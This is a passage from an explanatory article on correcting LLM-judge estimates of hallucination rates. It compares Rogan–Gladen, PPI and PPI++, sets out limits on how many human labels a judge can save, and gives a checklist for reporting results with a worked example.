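An evaluator using Rogan–Gladen here would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts and counting only the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited answers. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 0.85 on each if half the answers are hallucinated, and about 0.93 if 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate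 enough on an easier benchmark.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, and that PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any method of this kind can be for yes/no labels. They also tried the methods on votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Counting the same number of votes without a judge would give an interval about 24 points wide, so the judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were evidently too weak at predicting these votes to reduce the labelling needed.

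One advantage of Rogan–Gladen, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is that it can use labels from answers with a different hallucination rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the labelled answers come from an old version of a generator that hallucinated 33.3% of the time, and the new version hallucinates only 10% of the time. The judge will flag 16% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60, which is the correct 10%. Prediction-powered inference adds the 3.3-point difference from the old answers and gives 19.3%.

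Fiedler's results show that it is risky to assume a judge performs equally well on two generators. It is safer to label a random sample from each new version of the generator and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen with old labels is a fallback, and the evaluator should test it on at least a few new labels.

A newer method, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. These rates can differ between groups of answers, which would suit a judge that does well on famous bridges and badly on obscure ones.

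### How many labels a judge can save

In the comparison above, PPI++ made 200 labels as useful as about 293. Having the judge score more answers would raise this figure, but only to about 323. Dorner and colleagues proved that there is always such a limit:

> largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. A gain of 2 means that the estimate is as precise as one made from twice as many labels without the judge.

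They also proved that the gain can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the generator is right (and at least half the time). In hallucination terms, this means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are hallucinations to find. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are hallucinated and the judge makes 10 mistakes:

| The judge's mistakes | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
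| 10 false alarms, no misses | 1.8 |
| 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 1.25 |
| No false alarms, 10 misses | 1.0 |

All three judges are correct 90% of the time. The third never flags an answer, so its verdicts contain no information. The gain approaches 2 only when hallucinations are very rare and the judge catches all of them.

This limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. In tests by Dorner and colleagues on general knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the gain from yes/no verdicts stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. An evaluator testing a model near the frontier would still need at least half as many labels as without a judge.

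The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it often is when the judge can compare an answer with a reliable reference. If a judge with a reference had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, and 20% of answers were hallucinated, each human label could be as useful for estimating the rate as about 16 labels without the judge. Giving the judge good evidence therefore reduces the human labelling needed as well as improving individual verdicts.

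### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge results covers the statistics. A published hallucination rate also needs details about the prompt and the labels. Together, a report should state:

1. The definition of hallucination, and whether the rate is a share of answers or of claims.
2. The exact versions of the generator and the judge, the full scoring prompt, the evidence the judge received, and the rule for turning scores into flags.
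3. How many questions there were, how the evaluator chose them, and how many the generator refused to answer.
4. How the evaluator drew the labelled sample, who labelled it, what sources they used, whether they could see the judge's verdicts, and how often they agreed with each other.
5. The number of hallucinated and sound answers in the labelled sample and how many of each the judge flagged. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, *J* and kappa from these four numbers.
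6. The uncorrected rate, the corrected rate, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels as well as from the judged answers.
7. For a comparison, the same figures for each generator, the interval for the difference between their rates, and whether the corrections used shared or separate labels.
8. The number of repeated ratings, and how the interval allows for them.

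If *J* is low, or differs clearly between generators, the report should make a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one would bias the reported rate, which the correction is meant to prevent.

For the example with 200 labelled answers, the main result could read:

The judge flagged 300 of 1,000 answers (30%). Two fact-checkers, who could not see its verdicts, labelled another 200 randomly chosen answers and found hallucinations in 70. The judge had flagged 50 of those 70 and 14 of the 130 answers without hallucinations. Correcting the judge's rate with PPI++ gives an estimate of 34% (95% interval 28% to 39%).
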